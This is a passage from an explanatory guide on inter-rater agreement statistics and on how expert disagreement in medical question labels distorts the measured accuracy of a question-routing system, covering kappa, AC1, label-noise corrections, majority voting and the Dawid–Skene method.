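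Reporting agreement separately for each label is simpler and avoids most of the argument. When one of the two doctors called a question non-clinical, the other agreed half the time (4 out of 8). For clinical questions, the figure is 188 out of 192, or 98%. These are F1 scores for each class, with one doctor's labels treated as the reference. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of grading by language models, human annotators judged answers complete in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Despite this difference, both fit a raw agreement of about 88%, and both imply that when one annotator judged an answer complete, another agreed a little less than half the time.

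### How finely the categories are divided

In its 2000 paper, Ely's group measured agreement on its 64 generic question types. Seven investigators and four volunteers (three family doctors and a medical librarian) each coded the same 100 questions. On average they agreed on 55%, and kappa was 0.53. The two figures are close because, with so many types, chance agreement is only about 4%.

In an earlier round of coding by Ely and colleagues, all seven investigators had chosen the same type for 32 of 100 questions, and two or more had dissented on 42. One question was whether to pursue silent ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart without symptoms) in a woman of 80. Most coders classified it as managing a condition, but two classified it as choosing an evaluation. The team wrote 37 coding guidelines to settle such cases.

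Practice with the scheme seems to have mattered more than helping to design it. Kappa was similar among the investigators (0.55) and the volunteers (0.54), but it was 0.68 among the investigators who had coded questions before and 0.47 among the other seven coders. A developer who hires doctors to label a test set should therefore expect a kappa closer to 0.47 until the doctors have practised.

Much of the disagreement was between closely related types. When Ely and colleagues merged the 64 types into 26 categories, kappa rose to 0.62, and with five broad areas it reached 0.70.

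*Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* (Guo, Na and colleagues, 2017) also found that annotators agreed less on finer categories. Five annotators labelled 300 questions about high blood pressure from a Chinese health website, using a scheme with 48 categories at its finest level. Agreement was 0.63 at that level, 0.75 on the top two levels and 0.82 on the seven broadest areas.

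Guo and colleagues call these figures kappas, but they are percentage agreements. Like Ely's group, they reasoned that chance agreement is close to zero when there are many categories. That is reasonable for 48 categories, but not for seven when more than half of the questions concern treatment. Two annotators who labelled at random in the proportions the team found would match on roughly 31% of questions, so 82% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74. Even that may be too high, because many questions had both a main and a minor topic, and the team counted a match if either topic fitted the other annotator's labels. The finest-level figure of 0.63 should be compared with Ely's 55%, not with his kappa of 0.53, and the lenient matching could explain the difference. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss's kappa to cases that belong in more than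 one category, so researchers can now use kappa for questions with more than one topic.

Merging categories can never lower percentage agreement, because labels that matched before still match, but it can lower kappa. If a developer merged the four clinical classes of Ely's evidence taxonomy into one, the doctors would agree on nearly every question, but chance agreement would rise above 90% and kappa might fall. Agreement matters at the level of detail where the category changes what the system does. If the system sends doctors to the same prescribing guide for two neighbouring types, it makes no difference which one an expert chose.

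Urgency levels have an order, so some disagreements are worse than others. Weighted kappa accounts for this by giving partial credit for near misses. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that the weights can reduce credit evenly as the gap between labels grows or penalise large gaps more steeply. Weighted kappa suits a scale from "monitor at home" to "emergency department now", but it can make a serious disagreement look minor. If two physicians differ by one level on the asthma patient, for example, they disagree about whether the patient needs emergency care.

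### Short searches and long emails

The wording of the questions also affects agreement. In *Semantic annotation of consumer health questions*, Kilicoglu, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2018) labelled two collections at the US National Library of Medicine. One held 1,740 emails to the library's customer service, and the other held 874 questions that people typed into the search box of its health website. Counting punctuation marks as words, the emails averaged 55 words and the search-box questions between seven and eight.

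The emails are hard to read. In one, full of misspellings, the writer describes a woman who has been coughing up blood, the tests she had in 2012 and a later report of lung tuberculosis. The writer asks how to treat the disease, whether it is contagious, and how the people living with her can get tested. An annotator has to find all three questions before choosing a type for each.

The team measured agreement with F1, treating one annotator's labels as the reference for the other's. F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so the figures below are not kappas.

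| Question type | Emails | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Treatment | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Cause | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| General information | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Prognosis | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Diagnosis | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The collections differ in more than length. The emails had 33 possible types and the searches 26, because the team merged some rare types before labelling the searches. It had also revised its instructions by then, and used four annotators instead of seven. But agreement was higher for the searches even on types that were not merged, including the five in the table, so the smaller number of types cannot fully explain the difference.

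Annotators agreed poorly on rare question types in the emails. They used the label for support groups 12 times, but the two annotators of an email never both chose it for the same question. A router's score on such a type would depend almost entirely on whose labels the developer used.

Kilicoglu and colleagues contrast the emails with the rare-disease questions from Roberts's 2014 study, on which annotators reached an average kappa of 0.79. Those questions were well formed, with few misspellings. The LENOHA messages were even tidier, and the two specialists agreed on every clinical one, though the study reports no kappa. A developer whose users write long, rambling messages should measure agreement on those messages, because a figure from cleaned-up questions will probably be too high.

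Better instructions can raise agreement between annotators. In *Qcorp*, Guo, Na and Li (2018) had four annotators label 300 Chinese health questions and found an agreement of 0.67. The team discussed the disagreements and tightened the rules. The annotators then split into two pairs, and each pair labelled 300 new questions, with agreements of 0.88 and 0.92. Part of the rise may come from the change in group size, because four people match less often than two if all of them have to agree. The paper also reports 0.96 for the last 2,100 questions, but this measures independent agreement only if the team calculated it before the annotators discussed their differences, and the paper is unclear about that.

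### Agreement estimated from 30 or 64 items

Like accuracy, agreement is an estimate from a sample. An approximate standard error for Cohen's kappa is

SE = √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / n) / (1 − Pₑ)

The standard error of kappa for the two doctors is 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.83. Gwet's balanced example has half as many cases but a smaller standard error, 0.08, and an interval of about 0.34 to 0.68. The doctors' standard error is larger because kappa's denominator is 1 minus chance agreement. Their chance agreement is 92%, so the denominator is only 0.077, and dividing by it multiplies the sampling noise by 13. To estimate kappa to within 0.1, a researcher would need about 280 cases like Gwet's or 2,500 questions like the doctors'.

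Few medical data sets come close to that. Parekh and colleagues checked agreement on 30 of their 100 questions. The three annotators gave the same verdict on the answer's accuracy for 20 of the 30 (67%, Wilson interval 49% to 81%). The paper reports an AC1 of 0.67 for this judgement but no interval.

*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 64 passages to check a collection of 2,524 short passages from language models' answers to medical questions. Six annotators marked each of the 64 as true or false in general, and all six agreed on 52. Fleiss's kappa was 0.662. The paper gives no interval, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives about 0.5 to 0.8. Cohen's kappa for the 15 pairs of annotators ranged from 0.385 to 0.947. Some of that spread is probably chance, since the margin of error for a single pair on 64 passages is around 0.25 either way. Agreement was lower,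 at 0.472, when the annotators judged whether a passage was true for the particular patient.

The six annotators in that study could also see physicians' verdicts on the individual claims from which each passage was built. This is a sensible way to produce good labels, but because the annotators were partly copying the same source, they probably agreed more often than they would have without it.

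Intervals can also be too narrow. Ely and colleagues found a kappa of 0.54 on 50 questions from Iowa and 0.51 on 50 from Oregon, and reported the difference as highly significant (P < 0.001). With only 50 questions in each group, even a difference of 0.1 could easily arise from chance in which questions were drawn. The test seems to have allowed for little or none of this variation.

### "Moderate", "substantial" and 0.80

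Ely's group called its kappa of 0.53 "moderate", a term from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide.

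Other scales use different words for the same numbers. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians read ultrasound traces of blood flow, applied McHugh's stricter scale alongside the first. The next table applies both scales to some of the kappas in the medical studies above.

| Labels | Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
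| Ely's 64 question types | 0.53 | Moderate | Weak |
| Ely's five broad areas | 0.70 | Substantial | Moderate |
| Rare-disease question types | 0.79 | Substantial | Moderate |
| Triage levels for ChatGPT Health | 0.90 | Almost perfect | Strong |

The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from Klaus Krippendorff, who studied the content of mass media. He advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. He also said that the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. Someone counting themes in newspaper articles can accept more disagreement than someone deciding which messages a nurse will see first, so there is no special reason to use 0.80 as the cut-off in medicine.

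None of these scales accounts for how rare a class is or how many questions the experts labelled. In the table of overlaps, the two doctors' agreement is "fair" if they agree on three non-clinical questions, "moderate" if they agree on four and "substantial" if they agree on five. Iqbal's paper calls its value of 0.662 substantial, but the interval extends well into the moderate band. James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted and asks researchers to publish confidence intervals.

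The words are even less suitable for other coefficients. Vach and Gerke object strongly to using the Landis and Koch scale for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa and often much higher. On that scale, the two doctors' agreement is moderate by kappa but almost perfect by AC1. Guo's team made a related mistake by calling its percentage agreement of 0.63 "substantial". A reader needs to know the coefficient, the number of shared questions and the size of the smallest class before giving any of these words weight.

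### One expert on two occasions

A doctor may also disagree with their own earlier labels. Researchers measure this intra-rater agreement by giving the same expert the same questions again after a few weeks, without showing the first set of labels, and calculating the same coefficients. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* compared three readers of hip and knee replacement scans with one another, and each reader's first reading with their second.

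Intra-rater agreement, or how often experts repeat their own labels, limits how often two experts can be expected to agree with each other. If one doctor chooses a class for a question with probability p and another chooses it with probability q, and neither remembers earlier answers, they both choose it with probability pq. This is never more than (p² + q²) / 2, the average of their probabilities of choosing it twice. Adding this up over classes and questions shows that their expected percentage agreement with each other cannot exceed the average of their expected agreement with themselves. For example, two doctors who each repeat 80% of their own labels will agree with each other on at most 80% of questions, apart from sampling variation.

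Comparing the two kinds of agreement helps find the cause of a low kappa. If each doctor is consistent but the two disagree, they are probably using different definitions, as two careful doctors might with Ely's no-evidence class, and a clearer rule can fix that. If neither doctor can repeat their own labels, the question may lack information they need, such as how ill the patient looks, and discussing the question won't supply it. Ely's group and Kilicoglu's reported only agreement between different people, so their figures can't be used to tell these two causes apart.

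## What expert disagreement does to a measured accuracy

If the router sorts a question correctly but a doctor has mislabelled it, the result counts as an error, while a mistake they both make counts as a success. The size of the distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the router tends to make mistakes on the same questions as the doctor.

### How wrong labels change a score

Take a router with two classes and a true accuracy of a, and suppose that a share e of the reference labels are wrong. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent, so that a label is no more likely to be wrong on a question the router gets wrong. The router then matches the label when both are right, with probability a(1 − e), and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. (With two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer.) The measured accuracy is

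m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A router that is 98% accurate scores 93.2% when 5% of the labels are wrong. In a test of 1,000 questions it appears to make 68 mistakes, but in 49 of those cases the router is right and the label is wrong. With more than two classes, the router and the label can both be wrong and still disagree, so the score falls slightly further.

A developer who knows e can work backwards:

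a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

*TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, has an estimated label accuracy of 97.1%. Its best model scores 86.1%. If the task has two classes and the errors are independent, the model's true accuracy is about 88.4%, so label errors account for only about two of the 14 points between its score and 100%. The label accuracy was estimated from 197 clips checked by one listener, three of whose verdicts turned out to be wrong.

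Independent label errors also make routers look more alike, because they multiply any difference in accuracy by 1 − 2e, where e is the label error rate. If 10% of labels are wrong, two routers that are really five points apart will appear four points apart on average.

Labelling errors lower measured recall for a rare class far more than they lower measured overall accuracy. Suppose 40 of 1,000 questions are non-clinical and the doctor mislabels 5% of each class. The doctor then labels two non-clinical questions as clinical and 48 clinical questions as non-clinical, so 86 questions carry the non-clinical label. A perfect router would classify only 38 of those 86 as non-clinical. Its measured accuracy would be 95%, but its measured recall for non-clinical questions would be 44%. A developer who saw that recall would probably try to fix the router, even though all the errors are in the labels.

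### Working out the experts' accuracy

Developers seldom know the label error rate, but they can estimate it from how often experts agree. Suppose two doctors sort questions into two classes, each is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The probability q is their annotator accuracy. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

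If the doctors agree on 80% of questions, each is right about 88.7% of the time, so a perfect router would score about 88.7% against either doctor's labels. The quadratic also has a solution below 50%, which describes doctors who are usually wrong.

| Agreement between two experts | Accuracy of each expert, and score of a perfect router |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 88.7% |
| 70% | 81.6% |
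| 60% | 72.4% |

These figures are subject to the sampling error in the measured agreement. If two doctors agree on 160 of 200 questions, the Wilson interval for their agreement rate is 74% to 85%, which corresponds to an annotator accuracy of 85% to 92%.

The doctors may also differ in skill. If one is always right and the other is right 80% of the time, they too agree on 80% of questions. A perfect router would then score 100% against the first doctor's labels and 80% against the second's, and we couldn't tell from the agreement figure which doctor is more accurate.

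When there are many classes, two experts who are both wrong will rarely choose the same wrong class, so their agreement rate A is close to q², where q is each expert's accuracy. For Ely's 64 question types, on which coders agreed 55% of the time, q is √0.55, or about 74%. This estimate assumes that every question has one right type, the coders are equally accurate, their errors are independent and their wrong choices almost never match. The last assumption matters little, since the estimate would fall only to 71% if two wrong coders chose the same type half the time.

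Independence is harder to defend. If every coder had a 74% chance of being right on every question, all seven would be right on about 12 questions in 100. In an earlier round of coding, all seven chose the same type on 32. Some questions were evidently easier for everyone than others, which lowers the average accuracy implied by a given level of agreement. For example, two coders who were always right on 40 questions in 100 and right half the time on the other 60 would also agree on 55%, but their average accuracy would be 70%, not 74%.

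There is an upper limit that needs none of these assumptions except that each question has only one right class. When two experts disagree, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed

(1 + A) / 2

This is 90% for the two doctors and 77.5% for Ely's coders.

Agreement among later users of Ely's scheme has been no higher. In a Brazilian telemedicine study, *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?*, three assessors independently classified 20 records and agreed on 50% of them on average, which implies an accuracy of about 71%. Using another scheme, the Champlain BASE eConsult classification, they agreed on 83% of the same records, and both formulas give an accuracy of about 91%. The assessors then discussed their differences and divided the remaining records among themselves. The discussion may well have improved their labels, but they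 did not publish a second measurement of agreement.

### Is agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often claim that a system cannot match experts more often than the experts match one another. The table above already contradicts this, since a perfect router scores 88.7% when the doctors agree on 80%. The general result comes from subtracting the doctors' agreement from the router's score against one of them:

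m − A = (2q − 1)(a − q)

If the doctors are equally skilled and make independent errors, a router exactly as accurate as one doctor gets a score equal to the doctors' rate of agreement. As long as the doctors do better than chance, a router whose accuracy a is greater than a doctor's accuracy q scores above that rate, up to a limit of q.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the source of the claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a machine can perform. They collected six explicit statements of it, some by leading researchers, but neither they nor a professional literature search service found a source that established it. The mildest of the six calls agreement "the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". This is closer to the truth, because bad labels do limit what a test can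 measure, but the limit is the accuracy of the labels rather than the agreement between annotators.

The search also found six papers with 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. Some of these systems identified medical terms in clinical notes, and one detected heart attacks from patient records. The median score of the 20 was 0.84, and the median agreement was 0.75. Such results were unusual. Among the systems that did not score higher than agreement, the median score was 0.59 and the median agreement was 0.76.

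Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are not noise, because scores and agreement rise together among them, with a correlation of 0.81. This is weak support, because keeping only the cases in which one number exceeds another creates a correlation by itself. Two unrelated numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.5 after this selection. Some comparisons also set a system's F1 against the annotators' kappa. The two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text. Chance agreement is much higher for a router with two or three classes, where a system with 75% accuracy could appear to outperform doctors with a kappa of 0.6, even though the doctors agreed on 80% of questions.

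Simulations avoid these problems because the researcher controls the annotators. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes. Each item had a single numerical feature, and the higher its value, the more likely an annotator was to choose the positive class. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. A logistic regression classifier learned from the training labels. Over 100 repetitions, its average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, higher than the 0.58 between the two annotators. Its kappa was also higher, at 0.35 compared with 0.16.

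The classifier scored higher than the doctors because it was consistent. Suppose each doctor independently calls a certain kind of message urgent 60% of the time. Two doctors will agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of these messages, while a classifier that labels them all urgent will agree with each doctor on 60%.

Richie and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways. They gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how consistently each one labelled, let the annotators use a second feature that the classifier could not see, and made the classifier's own choices random in half of the settings. They ran each of the 54 resulting settings 400 times. The classifier fell below the annotators' agreement in eight of them. All eight included the hidden feature, and seven also had a randomised classifier. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent, shared the same threshold and gave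 the hidden feature the most weight.

The two annotators' different thresholds helped the classifier, which learned a compromise between them and so agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. But if one doctor applies the urgency rules properly and the other doesn't, a classifier halfway between them will still make mistakes, even though it agrees well with both.

The hidden feature in these simulations never had more than half the weight of the visible one. A router can be at a much greater disadvantage, for instance when the doctors who set the labels have read the patient's record and the router receives only one message. This may be why so many of the older systems in Boguslav and Cohen's search scored below the agreement between annotators. Low agreement still suggests that scores will probably be low. In the first simulation, classifier scores tended to be higher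 in runs where annotators agreed more.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI systems' answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, a model since superseded, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when it graded the same cases. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this score mainly to the physicians' disagreement, which they say limits how high any grader can score. A rough calculation suggests that the limit is higher than 0.709. Nearly all cases had two graders, so if their errors were independent, 77.5% agreement implies that each was right about 87% of the time. Since physicians passed 77% of the answers, a perfect grader would have a macro-F1 of about 0.78 against one physician, and a second physician would have about 0.68, which puts GPT-4.1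 between the two.

In the same analysis, physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on 13% when neither problem was present. The rate was also 13% where the medicine was uncertain. Adding a patient's age or the duration of a symptom to a test question may therefore reduce disagreement more than removing medically contentious questions, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

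### Showing that a router beats the average expert

When a router is more accurate than the doctors who labelled the test, its correct answers will sometimes be marked wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) describes a way to identify such systems without true labels, by comparing an upper bound on the experts' accuracy with a lower bound on the system's.

To find the maximum, Xu and colleagues note that two experts agree at least as often as they are both right. They assume that when one expert is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right too. The probability that both are right is then at least q₁q₂, and the experts' average accuracy is at most about

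√(average agreement between pairs of experts)

For 80% agreement this is 89.4%.

The minimum for the system's true accuracy is the share of questions on which it matches a label pooled from all the experts, for example by majority vote. This relies on a second assumption, that when the pooled label is wrong, the system is at least as likely to choose the true class as the pooled one. The system then gains no more marks by repeating the experts' mistakes than it loses by being right when they are wrong, so its true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy. If the minimum for the system is above the maximum for the experts, the system is more accurate than the average expert.

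Xu and colleagues applied this to a test in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other in 10,000 pairs. The annotators' maximum accuracy was 87.9%. SemBERT, a language model from 2020, scored 91.9%, and the method gave 99.97% confidence that the model was better than the average annotator. On a test that sorted text into five levels of sentiment, the maximum was 66.0% and the best model listed scored 59.1%, so the method could not show that the model beat the annotators.

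The square root is an approximation, and with few experts it can be too low. The doctor who is always right and the doctor who is right 80% of the time average 90% accuracy, which is above the square-root limit of 89.4%. Xu and colleagues also prove a strict version, but it is looser, at 90.4% for the sentence pairs. The simple limit (1 + A)/2 needs neither of their assumptions and gives 88.6% for the same pairs, which is still below SemBERT's score.

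Xu and colleagues' assumption about the system is more likely to fail, because a router trained on the same experts' labels may have learned their mistakes. The assumption held when they checked it on 100 pictures of coloured shapes with known answers, but those models were trained on computer-generated pictures, apparently without any labels from the annotators.

The method also needs a large test set. If the doctors agree on 80% of 200 questions and a router matches the pooled label on all 200, the confidence score still can't exceed about 71%. For a router that matches 95% of pooled labels, reaching 95% confidence takes more than 1,400 questions. This is partly because the method uses a deliberately cautious inequality, and ordinary confidence intervals would be narrower.

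### When experts and routers share mistakes

Independence can be dropped from the calculation of measured accuracy. With two classes, let r be the router's error rate, e the label error rate, and j the share of questions on which both are wrong. Then

m = 1 − r − e + 2j

The next table applies this to a router that is 90% accurate and labels that are 90% accurate.

| Questions on which both are wrong | Measured accuracy |
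|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% (all errors shared) | 100% |

The true accuracy is the same in every row. Shared mistakes distort agreement between doctors in the same way. Two doctors who agree on 80% of questions have an average error rate of 10% plus the share they both get wrong. If they share a misunderstanding that affects 10% of questions, they are right only 80% of the time on average, compared with 88.7% if their errors were independent.

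Routers learn such misunderstandings because machine learning works by finding patterns. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta created 3,000 artificial items, each with one feature and one of five true labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels.

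When the coder's mistakes were random, the network was more accurate than its score suggested, because it found no pattern in the mistakes and often gave the right answer where the label was wrong. When the coder overused the rarest of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas its score was higher than its true accuracy. The kappa at which this happened depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. For a very strong link, scores were inflated below a kappa of about 0.55. For moderate and strong links, they became inflated at kappas between 0.67 and 0.80, which researchers commonly tolerate. For a weak link, they could be inflated even above 0.80.

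A doctor might, for example, mark every message about chest discomfort as urgent, including those about a pulled muscle. The router would soon learn the rule, and every pulled-muscle message it sent to the emergency line would count as correct.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns among the questions on which two experts disagree. If the disagreements are random, knowing one expert's label should not help predict the other's. This test needs care when there are few classes, because the two labels always differ on these questions. With two classes, one label always determines the other, so it is better to check whether the disagreements go equally in both directions. In the earlier example, each doctor had four questions that only they called non-clinical, which does not suggest that either uses the class more freely. A split of eight to nil would suggest that one doctor does,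 with a P value of 0.008 on McNemar's exact test.

In the HealthBench data, consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained. The unexplained variation could be random, or it could include physicians' stable opinions about particular kinds of case. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. Statistical models can help when annotators' backgrounds are known. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping disagreements between groups, which might arise if emergency doctors and family doctors judged urgency differently.

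None of these checks can detect a mistake that all the experts make. High agreement may come from shared habits. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, had people and language models label the same items. Two leading models from different companies gave the same label on 67 of 90 items (kappa 0.60), while the kappa between human readers was 0.17. The five models tested had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with a team of professionals. The models' agreement with each other was poor evidence that their labels were right.

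A system's high score against one expert's labels does not prove that the expert labels well, because a system can also learn a wrong rule that the expert applies consistently. In *Relation between Agreement Measures on Human Labeling and Machine Learning Performance*, Passonneau, Lippincott and colleagues (2008) trained classifiers on the labels of seven annotators of art history texts. The classifiers did better on categories where the annotators agreed more, but their performance on one annotator's labels was unrelated to the quality of that annotator's work.

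### Three claims about routers

Calling a router "as good as doctors" usually means that it matches a doctor's labels about as often as another doctor would. A fair test scores the router and the second doctor against the first doctor's labels, then swaps the doctors and averages the results. If the doctors agree on 80% of questions, the router also averages 80%, and all their errors are independent, then all three are right about 88.7% of the time. The router could still be worse than the doctors on emergencies and better on routine questions. Noisy labels also shrink the measured gap between the router and the doctors, which makes the claim easier to support than it should be.

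If a router agrees with doctors more often than they agree with each other, and everyone's errors are independent, the router is more accurate than the average doctor. For example, if the doctors agree on 80% of questions and the router scores 85% against each, its true accuracy is about 95%. But a router with a true accuracy of 80% could also score 85% if it shared an error with each doctor on 8% of questions. A router trained on those doctors' labels might well share their errors in this way. The developer can find out which explanation is right by asking specialists who supplied no training labels to examine the questions on which the router and the doctors differ, without telling them who chose which class. The specialists also need to examine a sample of questions on which the router and both doctors agree, because comparing their answers can't reveal mistakes they all share.

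The third claim, "95% accurate" on labels with a moderate kappa, can't be judged without knowing how common each class is. The table below assumes two classes, a kappa of 0.5, and equally accurate doctors whose errors are independent. It uses one doctor's labels as the reference.

| Share of questions labelled urgent | Doctors' agreement | Score of a perfect router | Score for always answering "routine" |
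|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 85% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 91% | 80% |
| 4% | 96% | 98% | 96% |

In the first two rows, 95% is higher than a perfect router would score. The router may have learned the labelling doctor's habits, the test questions may have been easier than those used to measure kappa, or the reference labels may come from a panel and be more accurate than one doctor's. In the last row, 95% is possible but poor, because a program that never flags an urgent question would score higher.

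## Building one reference label from several experts

Reference labels from a single doctor are the cheapest to get, but they include all of that doctor's mistakes and habits. In the earlier example, where two doctors agree on 80% of questions, each is right 88.7% of the time and would mislabel about 23 of 200 questions.

A developer with labels from several doctors can take a majority vote, ask the doctors to discuss their differences, send disputed questions to a senior colleague, or use a statistical model that gives some doctors' labels more weight than others'. How much any of these methods improves on a single doctor's label depends on why the doctors disagree.

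### Voting, adjudication and discussion

Take three doctors who each have accuracy q and make independent errors. With two classes, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.887³ + 3 × 0.887² × 0.113 = 0.965

The majority vote cuts the number of wrong labels in a set of 200 from about 23 to 7. With five doctors, the majority would be right 98.8% of the time.

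Adjudication gets the same result for less money. When two doctors agree, a third vote can't change the majority, so the developer needs a third doctor only for the 20% of questions on which the first two differ. That takes 2.2 labels per question instead of 3. If the adjudicator is right on a share s of the disputed questions, the final labels have an accuracy of

q² + 2q(1 − q)s

A perfect adjudicator would raise the accuracy to 98.7%. The adjudicator never sees the other 1.3% of questions, because both doctors made the same mistake on them. An adjudicator who did no better than a coin toss on the disputed questions would leave the accuracy at 88.7%, the same as one doctor's. This is a real possibility, because disputed questions tend to be the hard ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an adjudicator's label is one more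 expert opinion, since another adjudicator might have chosen differently.

Discussion can recover information that a vote loses. If one doctor notices that a message mentions pregnancy and the other two miss it, the majority label will be wrong, but a short conversation would probably correct it. But discussion also lets the most senior or most confident doctor decide, and afterwards nobody can measure how far the doctors agreed independently. The doctors should therefore record their labels before they talk, and the developer should keep the labels from before and after the discussion.

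### When voting gains little

A vote helps because independent mistakes rarely coincide. In the next table, every doctor is still 88.7% accurate, but there are some questions that all of them get wrong, for instance because they misread a category's definition in the same way. Their other mistakes are independent.

| Questions all doctors get wrong | Agreement between two doctors | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
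|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| 3% | 85% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 88% | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 97% | 89.9% | 90.0% |

When experts tend to make the same errors, they agree more often but their majority vote is less accurate. A developer who saw 88% agreement and assumed independent errors would expect the majority vote of three experts to be right 98.9% of the time, but the true figure is 93.8%. Adding more doctors with the same training hardly improves the vote's accuracy.

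Voting can fail to improve labels even when the experts share no misunderstanding. Suppose three doctors are certain and correct on 60% of questions and each toss a coin on the other 40%. Any two of them agree on 80% of questions, and each is right on 80%. Their majority vote is also right on 80%, because the majority of three coin tosses is itself a coin toss. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that voting improves labels most when every question is equally hard, and may not help noticeably when difficulty varies a lot.

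The rate of agreement among three doctors can't distinguish these two situations, because all three would agree on 70% of questions in either case. Five doctors would split three to two on 10% of questions if their errors were independent and every question were equally hard, but on 25% if they were guessing at random on the hard questions. Asking five doctors to label the same hundred questions would therefore usually show which description is closer.

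Abercrombie and Rieser (2022), in *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, had three crowdworkers and an advanced nurse practitioner label questions from Reddit as non-medical, non-serious, serious or critical. Combining the crowdworkers' labels by vote raised their agreement with the nurse from an alpha of 0.74 to 0.86 on whether a question was medical, and from 0.42 to 0.58 on how serious it was. Abercrombie and Rieser concluded that lay workers may be good enough to recognise medical questions but not to grade their seriousness. Voting can correct one worker's mistakes, but it can't make up for clinical training that all the workers lack. However, the nurse was the only expert, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from the nurse's own mistakes.

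### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careful doctor and a careless one equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each expert's reliability without knowing any true labels. It works in four steps:

1. Guess the true labels. The starting probability of each class is the share of doctors who chose it, so a message that two of three doctors called urgent starts as 67% urgent.
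2. Treat the guesses as true. Estimate how common each class is, and draw up an error table for each doctor, with the probability of every label the doctor might give to a question in each class. The 67% urgent message counts as two-thirds of an urgent message and one-third of a routine one.
3. Update the guesses. For each class, multiply its share of all questions by the probabilities of the labels that the doctors gave, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.
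4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that after several rounds the method estimates that 20 of 200 messages are urgent. Doctor A recognised 18 of the 20 and raised two false alarms among the 180 routine messages. Doctors B and C each recognised 12 and raised nine false alarms. The third step then looks like this for a message that A calls urgent and the other two call routine:

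Urgent: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0144

Routine: 0.90 × 0.0111 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0090

The probability that the message is urgent is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0090), or 61%, so the method labels it urgent even though most of the experts did not. This is sensible if A is as accurate as estimated, but the estimate of A's false-alarm rate comes from only two messages. If A had raised four false alarms instead of two, the probability would drop to 44%, and every message with this pattern of labels would change from urgent to not urgent.

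Rare classes make this worse. An error table for the five classes of Ely's evidence taxonomy has 20 separate probabilities per doctor, and those for non-clinical questions would come from about eight questions. If a doctor seems to have labelled all eight correctly, the method sets that doctor's chance of mislabelling a non-clinical question to zero. It will then never treat a question as non-clinical if that doctor called it clinical, whatever the others chose. Adding a small imaginary count to each cell of the table prevents this.

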